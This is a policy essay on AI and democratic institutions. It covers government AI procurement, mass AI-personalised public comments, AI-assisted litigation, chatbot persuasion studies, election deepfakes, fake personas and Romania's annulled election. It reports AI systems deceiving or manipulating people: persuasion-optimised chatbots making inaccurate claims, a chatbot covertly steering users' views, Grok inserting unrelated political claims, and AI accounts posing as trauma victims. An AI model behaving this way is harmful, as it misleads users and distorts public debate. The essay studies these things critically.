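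The obvious objection is that Congress is gridlocked and knows little about AI. The article accepts the concern but argues that an automated executive without stronger oversight would be worse. Under its proposal, inaction by Congress would block many new government uses of AI that can now go ahead without its approval. This would protect people from a dangerous system, but it could also keep a useful one from investigators for years.

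The plan is weakest when one disciplined party controls both Congress and the presidency, since a majority that supports the president could approve whatever the president wanted. Even then, the president would have to describe the system to members of the other party, who could raise the alarm. Passing the ban in the first place would be harder, because the president could veto it and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

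### Dividing control

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers and that no single leader, agency or company control the most capable systems. Whether this protects anyone depends on how officials use the systems. In another invented example, three independently built models would each comply with a particular unlawful order half the time. The order would be carried out one time in eight if all three had to agree, but seven times in eight if officials could use whichever model agreed.

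More suppliers can therefore make abuse easier. Abuse would be harder if each model had to do an essential part of the task, or if a court or an independent inspector controlled one of the systems. The benefit shrinks if the models fail in the same situations, which is likely when their developers train them on similar text with similar methods. Requiring approval from several systems would also slow urgent military decisions, so it suits arrests and domestic surveillance better than missile defence.

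The Pentagon could turn from one AI supplier to another, and no rule required the suppliers to agree with each other. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the time the government cut ties with Anthropic.

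## Machine-written comments, letters and lawsuits sent to public bodies

People outside government can also use AI to write to public bodies. Regulators usually have to invite comments before they make a rule, legislators' offices read letters from voters, and courts accept claims from people without lawyers. These channels date from a time when a submission took effort to write and most people didn't send one.

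### The campaign against gas-heater rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted on rules to move households from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. Heat pumps were to reach 30 per cent of heater sales by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2036, and manufacturers would have paid $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The district estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives, according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

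Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas (SoCalGas), and he did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

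Klink and Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, described their method in a sponsored Campaigns & Elections article, *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*. CiviClick approached more than half a million people from its database, explained the technical rules in terms of household costs, and produced personalised messages instead of a form letter. When the district amended the rules halfway through, the campaign started again and generated three times as many emails as in the first round.

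On those figures, the campaign produced about one message for every 25 people it approached. CiviClick guarantees its clients a set number of messages if it can build an audience 40 to 50 times that number, which for half a million people would mean 10,000 to 12,500 messages. The campaign produced many more, but this isn't evidence of forgery, since one person could have written in both rounds.

The district's staff became suspicious. One email thanked its executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. These may have been forged, or the platform may have sent them on its users' behalf. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

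Even if those five were a random sample of all the named senders, the share who knew nothing about the messages could be from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, because people who discover that a stranger has used their name have more reason to reply, though they might also mistake the district's question for spam. The district called its check inconclusive.

It is also unclear whether AI wrote the emails. Clevinger denies using AI in this campaign, although he confirms that CiviClick offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district did not establish that the comments were AI-generated. Critics have gone beyond this evidence. Sierra Club's press release *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) refers to more than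 20,000 "AI-generated comments". Associations of California's cities and counties told legislators that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of the messages, when the number was three. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1159* (2026).

### Whether the emails changed the vote

The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five and sent them back to a committee. A change of sides by two members would have reversed the result. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. Klink said in an article promoting CiviClick that the company's work "made the ultimate difference", but consultants have a commercial reason to take credit for a victory.

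The board was under much other pressure. Klink counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* reported that a coalition that included SoCalGas had got the rules weakened and delayed before the vote. The federal prosecutor in Los Angeles warned the board that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. About 250 people joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs.

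Nobody can show that the emails decided the outcome, because members who voted no had several other reasons to. A record of how each member intended to vote before the emails arrived would be better evidence. Real opposition can also exist alongside fake comments. Canary Media found dozens of comments with apparently false names or addresses in an Ohio dispute over a solar farm, but the regulators responded that there was substantial public opposition anyway.

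A campaign near San Francisco raises similar doubts. The Bay Area Council, a business-backed advocacy group, paid a software company that uses AI for at least 85 letters to the Bay Area's air regulator. The regulator's staff recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. According to *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026), the oil company gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter as the campaign, but neither Chevron nor the council would say what the money was for.

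### Fake comments before chatbots

Large-scale fraud using fake public comments predates ChatGPT. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telecommunications, received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that around 18 million were fake, including millions submitted by one college student. *Fraudulent malattributed comments in agency rulemaking* quotes Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who opposed the repeal, as saying that fraudsters may have stolen the identities of as many as 9.5 million people.

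The fraudsters needed little more than lists of names and a program that could fill in a form. Regulators uncovered the bots only because hundreds of thousands of comments were so similar, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. A language model removes that clue by writing each comment differently. The Los Angeles campaign involved about a thousandth as many messages as arrived in 2017, but they were harder to dismiss as copies.

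In 2020, when the technology was still crude, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether officials could tell AI-written messages from human ones. They emailed about 7,200 state legislators on six issues, including guns, taxes and health care. Students wrote half the messages, and GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote the other half, according to The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. They sent 32,398 emails in all and used the reply rate to measure how credible each type seemed, they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. The reply rate for the AI-written emails was only about two percentage points lower.

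A reply doesn't prove that a legislator believed the letter, let alone changed her mind, since offices often send standard answers. But today's models write far better than GPT-3, so an official now has little chance of recognising a machine-written letter by its style. Replying can still expose a forged name. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders knew nothing about the emails.

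### Cheap to write, costly to read

Officials could traditionally learn from a letter both what the writer thought and that the writer cared enough to take the time to write it. Kreps and Kriner argue in *How AI Threatens Democracy* (2023) that legislators have strong reasons to respond to people with firm views on an issue, and that letters help to identify these people. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator and former mayor, told Planning Magazine that public participation depends on "some friction, some effort". If AI reduces the effort to zero, he said, a politician can no longer tell what really matters to the public.

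Suppose a rule affects 100,000 residents. If it takes an hour to object, only the 200 who care most will write, and an official who spends three minutes on each letter will finish in 10 hours. If AI cuts the hour to a minute, 10,000 people will write. The 200 are still among them, but the official can't pick them out and would need 500 hours to read everything. The official can no longer use the number of letters to judge how many residents care strongly, even though every letter is genuine.

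Long before AI, petitions and form letters made it easy to object. Officials learned to give a thousand identical postcards less weight than a thousand separate letters. Personalised messages get around this, and Clevinger presented them as an advantage over other platforms.

The damage depends on how a public body uses the messages it receives. US federal agencies have to answer the important arguments about a proposed rule, but they can answer a thousand versions of one argument together, so a flood of messages mostly takes up staff time. Elected politicians on a regional board are more likely to care how many messages they receive, so a flood can mislead them about public opinion.

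Before AI tools, the effort of writing to a public body favoured people with spare time and confidence in writing, as well as people with strong views. A couple in Kent, England, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing a planning application near their home. They then built Objector, an AI service that finds possible grounds for objecting to a development and drafts the letter. Experts warned that such tools could bring the planning system to a halt, but they might also give a tenant who works nights a first realistic chance to object.

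### Claims from people without lawyers

This trade-off is harder to manage in a court, because each claimant is entitled to a decision and a judge can't treat a thousand claims as one opinion. Chatbots help people write claims they couldn't have written alone, including claims that have no merit or rely on invented cases. The other side may then have to pay a lawyer to check whether the cases exist.

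An invented example shows why little can be learned from the number of filings alone. A court receives 1,000 claims a year from people without lawyers, and 300 of them are good. Once people can use chatbots, it receives 2,000 a year, of which 500 are good. Each year, 200 more people with good claims reach a judge, even though the share of good claims has fallen from 30 to 25 per cent.

They may not get an answer soon. If the court can decide only 1,200 of these claims a year, its backlog grows by 800 a year and reaches two years of work after three years. The 300 people who would have sued anyway are then worse off. To find out whether AI has widened access to justice, researchers would need to follow a sample of cases to the end and record how many claimants won, how many claims judges dismissed at the start, and how long everyone waited.

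A legislature that wanted to keep the 200 good claims could fund more judges or simplify procedures. Courts acting alone might just make it harder to sue, as Arbel fears.

### Private substitutes and the narrow corridor

Samuel Hammond, who writes on technology and government, expects many people to give up on overloaded institutions and pay for private alternatives. His essays, *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), start from the economist Ronald Coase's explanation of why firms exist. A company that hires a contractor for every task has to find each one, agree on terms and check the work. When these "transaction costs" are high, employing people directly is cheaper.

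Hammond argues that governments grew for similar reasons. Residents could in principle negotiate with every factory that pollutes their air, but it is easier for a government to tax pollution. AI makes searching, bargaining and monitoring easier, so private arrangements that were once impractical become attractive. Companies also adopt AI faster than governments, which must respect constitutional rights and follow their own procedures.

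His example is ride-hailing. In about five years, he writes, taxis' share of trips in markets like New York fell from roughly 90 to 10 per cent, and platforms such as Uber took over much of the work of checking drivers and setting prices. In his scenario for the Foundation for American Innovation, something similar happens to courts and regulators between 2032 and 2035. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and civil and commercial disputes move to private arbitration, where AI judges read huge amounts of evidence and decide in an afternoon. Some regulators suffer the equivalent of a "denial of service" attack, in which hackers disable a website by flooding it with requests. Consumers come to rely on private ratings and insurers instead.

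This would displace courts without anyone deciding to abolish them. But New York's taxi commission adapted even as it lost ground, and it still licenses Uber's drivers and sets rules on their pay. Private arbitration also depends on courts, because a winner whose opponent refuses to pay needs a judge to enforce the award.

Private substitutes for public bodies can also be flooded. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate about 5,000 couriers' claims one by one, as its own contracts required. Some public functions have no obvious private substitute. Smog from a gas heater, for example, reaches people who have no contract with its owner or manufacturer, so a rating service would do little to protect them.

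Hammond later developed the argument with Bullock and Krier in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), which borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Liberty survives in the corridor, where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. If society is too weak, the state becomes despotic, and if the state is too weak, it can't protect anyone.

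Bullock and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks, could make a state too powerful or too weak. A government could use AGI to control its citizens, or AGI could spread so quickly among private groups that the state lost its legitimacy and its ability to govern. The researchers recommend technical safeguards, human oversight within public bodies, and regulation that can adapt.

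The corridor is more a metaphor than a testable theory, since it gives no way to measure how close a country is to the edge. It does illustrate a real difficulty in responding to floods of messages. A regulator that can't tell citizens from bots is losing its ability to govern, but if it identifies and tracks everyone who writes to it, it moves towards excessive state control.

### Identity checks and fees

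California responded with SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records no votes against it in either chamber's final vote. Under several state laws on public meetings, public records and rule-making, an AI system no longer counts as a "person" or "member of the public". According to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), the law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a public agency. People may still use AI to write their own comments, as long as they don't send many more than an ordinary person would.

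The law may change little. The legislative committee noted in its analysis that no agency was treating AI systems as people. The law lets agencies use the detection tools that California requires AI companies to provide, but those tools cover audio, images and video, not text. The ban on impersonation applies only if somebody uses AI, so if Clevinger's denial is true, the ban would not have covered the Los Angeles emails even if CiviClick had forged every name.

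Identity checks would deal with forged names more directly, and the air district is considering a secure portal for comments. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed SB 1159, points out that people are allowed to comment at local public meetings in California under an alias. A worker who wants to complain about her employer's pollution might stay silent if she had to prove her identity. Asking for a postcode puts off fewer people, but a campaign with a database of real residents already has their postcodes.

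Ballot initiatives, which let citizens propose a law and put it to a public vote, have a stronger check than emails to regulators, which can't be compared with a signature on file. AI can help campaigners draft a measure, but in California they still need hundreds of thousands of signatures from registered voters, and county officials compare a random sample with the voter rolls. This check tests only the signers' identity, though, and campaigns with enough money pay people to collect signatures.

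A fee would discourage some mass submissions, as the effort of writing once did, but it would deter residents more than well-funded campaigns. At one dollar per comment, an industry campaign would pay $20,000 to send 20,000 emails, a small sum when a rule threatens its sales, while some residents would decide not to comment. Courts already charge filing fees and waive them for people who can't pay, but they have to spend time reviewing the waiver applications.

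### Sampling, sorting and deliberation

Random samples avoid much of the problem, because the public body chooses whom to ask. By polling 1,000 randomly chosen residents, the air district could estimate public opinion to within about three percentage points, and no number of emails could change the result. Kreps and Kriner consider polls mostly safe from AI manipulation for now, but they worry that most people know little about any particular policy, so a poll on furnace emissions might record opinions that people formed while answering.

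Sampling could also improve the check on senders. If the district had reached 200 randomly chosen people named as senders and 120 had denied writing, it could have estimated that between 53 and 67 per cent of the messages were false. Its staff would have had to telephone or visit people until nearly all of them answered, which takes more work than sending 172 enquiries but much less than verifying 20,000 emails.

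US agencies are starting to use AI to sort public comments. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses it to judge whether comments support or oppose a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses it to categorize them. Sorting comments by argument is useful because it could reduce 20,000 emails to a few dozen points that staff can answer. Counting supporters and opponents is riskier because, even if the tool labels every email correctly, the totals may only reflect which side paid for the larger campaign.

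Sorting can also bury the one unusual comment that points out a mistake in the rule. Agencies have a legal duty to reason about their decisions, which will be hard to demonstrate if nobody can explain why the software grouped or ignored a comment. Staff could reduce this risk by reading a random sample from every group. Some agencies are considering screening out comments that seem AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). That could silence people who used a chatbot because they write poor English.

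AI could also help citizens work out a position together. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested this with a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Their study, published in Science in 2024, involved more than 5,000 people in Britain. Members of small groups each wrote their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to select a statement, then revised it in response to the members' criticism.

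Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. The successful statements included the minority's objections as well as the majority's view. The researchers repeated the exercise with a group chosen to be representative of the British population and got similar results.

The 56 per cent rate is a modest advantage, and the human mediators weren't trained professionals. The machine doesn't check facts, so a group that shares a false belief about heating costs could agree on a statement that repeats it. Group members also exchange written opinions through the system instead of talking to one another, and may get little practice at handling disagreement, a skill Hartzog and Silbey fear people will lose.

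A public body could combine this method with a random sample, so that a few hundred residents discuss a proposed rule and nobody can add names to the list of participants. An interest group would then have more reason to influence the question the residents are asked and the briefing material they receive.

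## AI persuasion and advertising in elections

Election officials check voters against a register and count each of them once, which most public consultations don't do, so machine-written messages of the kind that flood regulators can't change an election result by themselves. Anyone who wants to win an election with AI has to change what real voters think, or whether they turn out. Researchers have tested how well chatbots do this in experiments with about 100,000 people. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertising for the first time, which provided a test outside the laboratory.

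### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for the statement, and then rated it again. On average, their ratings moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than those of a control group.

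In these experiments, giving the model personal information added less than half a point on average to how far it moved opinion, though many people fear that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each person. Larger models did better, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training differed by 3.5 points in how far they moved opinion. The most effective instruction was to use plenty of facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive.

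The researchers also trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which is about the same as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign therefore doesn't need the best model or a large budget to build a persuasive chatbot.

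Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking software rated 81 per cent of all the models' claims as accurate, but telling the more persuasive version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share from 78 to 62 per cent. Conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. The model that chose replies scored them only on how far they would move opinion, so a false claim could score as well as a true one.

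Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message in this study. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message in the United States.

### Voters in three countries

Votes are usually harder to change than opinions on policy, so Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. Before the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned each of 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* They instructed the chatbots to be polite and stick to facts.

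*AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, one in 21 people who had not planned to vote for Harris said they would after using it, and the equivalent figure for the pro-Trump chatbot was one in 35. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but was substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

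The effects were larger among about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where roughly one in ten said they would change their vote. Americans had known Trump as a politician for nearly a decade, which may have made them harder to persuade, but the experiments can't separate this from other differences between the countries.

Chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries. In the Nature commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) suggest that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". If so, telling two rival chatbots to be truthful won't make them equally accurate.

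About a third of the effect on American voters remained after a month, according to the referees' reports on *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025).

### Newer models and longer follow-ups

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and it also outperformed the canvassers.

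AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

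The researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Because some of AI's effect lasted this long, it is unlikely to have come only from participants telling researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. But a campaign that talked to voters in January could expect little of the benefit to remain in November.

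Winning an election also requires supporters to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most people to sign a petition. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for gaining signatures. Conversations mostly changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, but mostly gained signatures from people who already did. A campaign might therefore gain more by using AI to get its own supporters to vote than by using it to win over its opponents'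 supporters. The study didn't measure voting, though, and going to a polling station takes much more effort than signing a petition online.

### From a paid conversation to an election

These participants were all paid to talk about politics with a chatbot. Outside such studies, a chatbot's owner would have to bring up politics with people who were using it for something else. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed immediately. A more careful company might try to influence users less obviously.

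In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this possibility by building a chatbot service and recruiting 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began arguing with one group about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against the view each person had given earlier, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. A second group used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks. A third group did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation as part of a survey.

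| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so a shift of 0.034 standard deviations is tiny. The true shift in the hypothetical vote could plausibly be anything from zero to nearly four points, and a shift at the top of that range would be enough to decide many close elections.

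One obstacle was getting basic income to come up in conversation. The researchers chose it because it comes up naturally in talk about jobs and money, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but only a third of the stealth group had encountered the subject after five weeks. They then added economic news and suggested topics to the service, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end.

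Low exposure is only part of the explanation. Velez and his co-authors estimate that stealth persuasion moved even the people it reached by only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. A remark about basic income in a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than several minutes of argument.

People also choose their sources and can stop using a chatbot that annoys them. Participants in the stealth group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much as the others during the experiment. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people per conversation but would risk losing customers.

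Most of the experiments gave participants one side of an argument and measured their opinions minutes later. In a real campaign, voters also see the rival's advertisements, read the news and talk to their families. If both campaigns used equally good chatbots, much of their effects would cancel out.

Party loyalty is probably the largest obstacle to AI persuasion. Basic income has had supporters in both American parties, so people could change their minds about it without feeling they had changed sides. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues and in prominent elections. They add that people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, who are often the hardest to persuade.

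A hypothetical example shows how these limits combine. Suppose that a million people vote, that 5 per cent of them discuss the election with a chatbot that favours one candidate, and that 3 per cent of those switch to her from her rival. The chatbot has then won her 1,500 supporters. If only a third of them still support her on election day, she gains 500 votes and her rival loses 500, which changes the gap between them by 1,000 votes, or 0.1 percentage points. That would decide only a very close race. A company that controlled the most popular chatbot could reach far more than 5 per cent of voters, but it would have to persuade them without putting them off.

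The field experiment may understate how persuasive a determined company's chatbot could be. The researchers told their chatbot to be restrained, gave it no special training in persuasion and studied a single issue for two months. Participants also knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, which could have made them more wary than ordinary users.

### AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms

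Campaigns can pay to put advertisements in front of people, which avoids the problem of exposure. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 campaigns. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by 11 October 2026 the project had counted more than $137 million spent on 220 videos made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports a later total of $187 million, with about 90 per cent of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups.

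Those totals are rough. The Wesleyan Media Project looked for ads with AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for images that looked artificial, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) describes the result as an undercount. But the total also includes ads in which AI supplied only an ordinary shot, such as a handshake, so it is a poor guide to how much campaigns spent on deception. The total was also a small part of all advertising. Spending on Senate races came to $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October alone, according to the project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

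Republicans say AI ads are cheaper and easier to make than traditional ones, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, thinks Republican voters are also more tolerant of AI ads because the party's leaders support the AI industry.

The best-known example came from the Senate race in Texas. An ad for the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering a monologue about God and gender that Talarico never gave. A deepfake is a video like this one, in which a real person appears to say or do something he didn't. Talarico replied that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race" and pointed out that he had tried to ban deepfakes as a legislator.

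More than 70 per cent of the 220 videos carried no notice that they used AI. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported in June that campaigns were under no general obligation to include one, although some did so voluntarily. Franz and Ridout (2026) blame a patchwork of state laws in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*. A notice matters much more on a fabricated speech than on a stock shot of a handshake, and the 70 per cent figure doesn't separate the two.

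Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), NPR's report after the election, describes him as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, and Republicans suffered heavy losses generally. In The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*, a reporter recalled that three school-board candidates in Ohio who had published AI-generated clips of their opponents also lost the previous autumn.

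These results are weak evidence about the ads' effect. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfake, and a bad year for Republicans would have hidden a small benefit from it. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show an ad in some randomly chosen areas and not in others, then compare the votes. The results do show that producing more deepfakes than a rival is not enough on its own to win.

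Some of the harm might not appear in the election result. Ridout worries that candidates will spend their time correcting falsehoods instead of presenting their plans, and that voters will conclude they can't believe anything. A politician caught on a genuine recording could then dismiss it as AI-generated. Some Republican strategists also fear a backlash, since voters who recognise a deepfake may decide the campaign behind it is dishonest. Both reactions could help make voters harder to fool, but widespread distrust would also make it harder for honest campaigns to inform them.

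### Coordinated AI personas

An advertisement usually names whoever paid for it, but the operator of a persona, an invented person with a name, a history and a social media account, stays hidden. With a language model, one operator can give hundreds of personas their own opinions and writing styles, have them answer real people, and coordinate what they promote. As with fake public comments, repeated wording no longer reveals that the accounts are fake.

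Personas can persuade people directly, and they can also mislead people about what others think. Suppose 30 people discuss a candidate in a local forum, and 20 support her while 10 oppose her. If an operator adds 15 hostile personas, the candidate appears to be losing 25 to 20. Her real supporters may then keep quiet, and a journalist who reads the forum may report that the town has turned against her.

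In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a Russian network of 968 accounts on X, many of which posed as Americans. The operators had used AI-assisted software to create the profiles and post from them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way text conversations with members of the public.

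There is much less evidence about their effect. The closest thing to a field test was an experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich, who secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some claimed to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. After the forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish it. Their draft reported that the AI comments changed minds several times as often as human ones. But people go to that forum to hear opposing arguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most voters.

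Investigators can count only the networks of fake accounts they detect, and a well-run network would be hard to detect. Identity checks would make fake personas more expensive, but they would also make it harder for people to write anonymously, as they would in public consultations. Platforms could instead look for accounts that repeatedly act together, which requires less personal information but depends on platforms being willing to do it.

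### Romania's annulled election

American courts and election officials largely left it to voters to judge the midterm deepfakes. Romania's Constitutional Court took the most drastic step available to it and annulled an entire presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. The court confirmed that result on 2 December, then annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off.

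Before the court annulled the election, Romania's president declassified intelligence reports on Georgescu's campaign. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and undeclared payments to people who promoted him. The court said the campaign had used "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" without transparency and in breach of election law.

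That wording gives AI a larger role than the published evidence supports. The reports mainly described coordinated accounts, paid influencers and a recommendation system that showed their videos to many people. The recommendation system is a form of AI, but nobody has publicly shown that chatbots, deepfakes or AI personas won Georgescu his votes. A similar campaign would have been possible several years earlier.

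In the short term, the court stopped a candidate it believed had gained an unfair advantage. It also discarded more than nine million votes, most of them presumably honest, based on evidence the public could not fully examine. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts should not annul elections based on classified intelligence alone.

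Officials barred Georgescu from the new election, held in May 2025. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, won the first round with about 41 per cent, slightly more than his and Georgescu's combined share in November. He lost the run-off to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, by about 46 per cent to 54. Support for the far right evidently did not depend on the TikTok accounts, though the accounts may have determined which far-right candidate benefited.

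In Merkel's terms, the court resisted and the country recovered, because it held another election and the loser let the winner take office. In most countries, voters would come to see annulment as a way to remove unwelcome winners if courts used it often. A faster check on undeclared payments during the campaign would have done less damage than annulling the election, and would have worked whether or not anyone used AI.

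### AI as a voter's aid

Voters can use the same technology to check politicians. Someone who saw the Paxton ad could ask a chatbot with web search whether Talarico ever made that speech. Voters could also have it compare a senator's promises with her voting record. This used to take an evening of research, and most people didn't do it.

Many European voters use voting advice websites, which compare their answers to a questionnaire with the parties' positions. People have to prepare those positions in advance, so the websites tend to cover only the main issues and elections. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* proposes chatbots for contests within a party, where such help is scarcer. A chatbot can search for candidates' statements on demand and explain them at the voter's level in dozens of languages. The toolkit is a set of instructions for existing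 chatbots, written to limit invented facts and political bias. This makes it cheap to adopt, but its performance depends on how well each model follows the instructions.

Some evidence suggests that chatbots can correct false beliefs. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found that conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. In Velez and colleagues' own study, an openly persuasive conversation had a smaller effect on views of basic income. However, participants in the conspiracy theory trials had agreed to have the conversation, as they had in the persuasion experiments.

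Few people seem to ask chatbots about elections or how to vote. In an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 conversations, about 0.51 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. At that rate, a person who had ten conversations a week would discuss the election about once in 20 weeks. Some people ask often and many never ask, but the low average suggests that both the danger of biased answers and the benefit of good ones are still limited.

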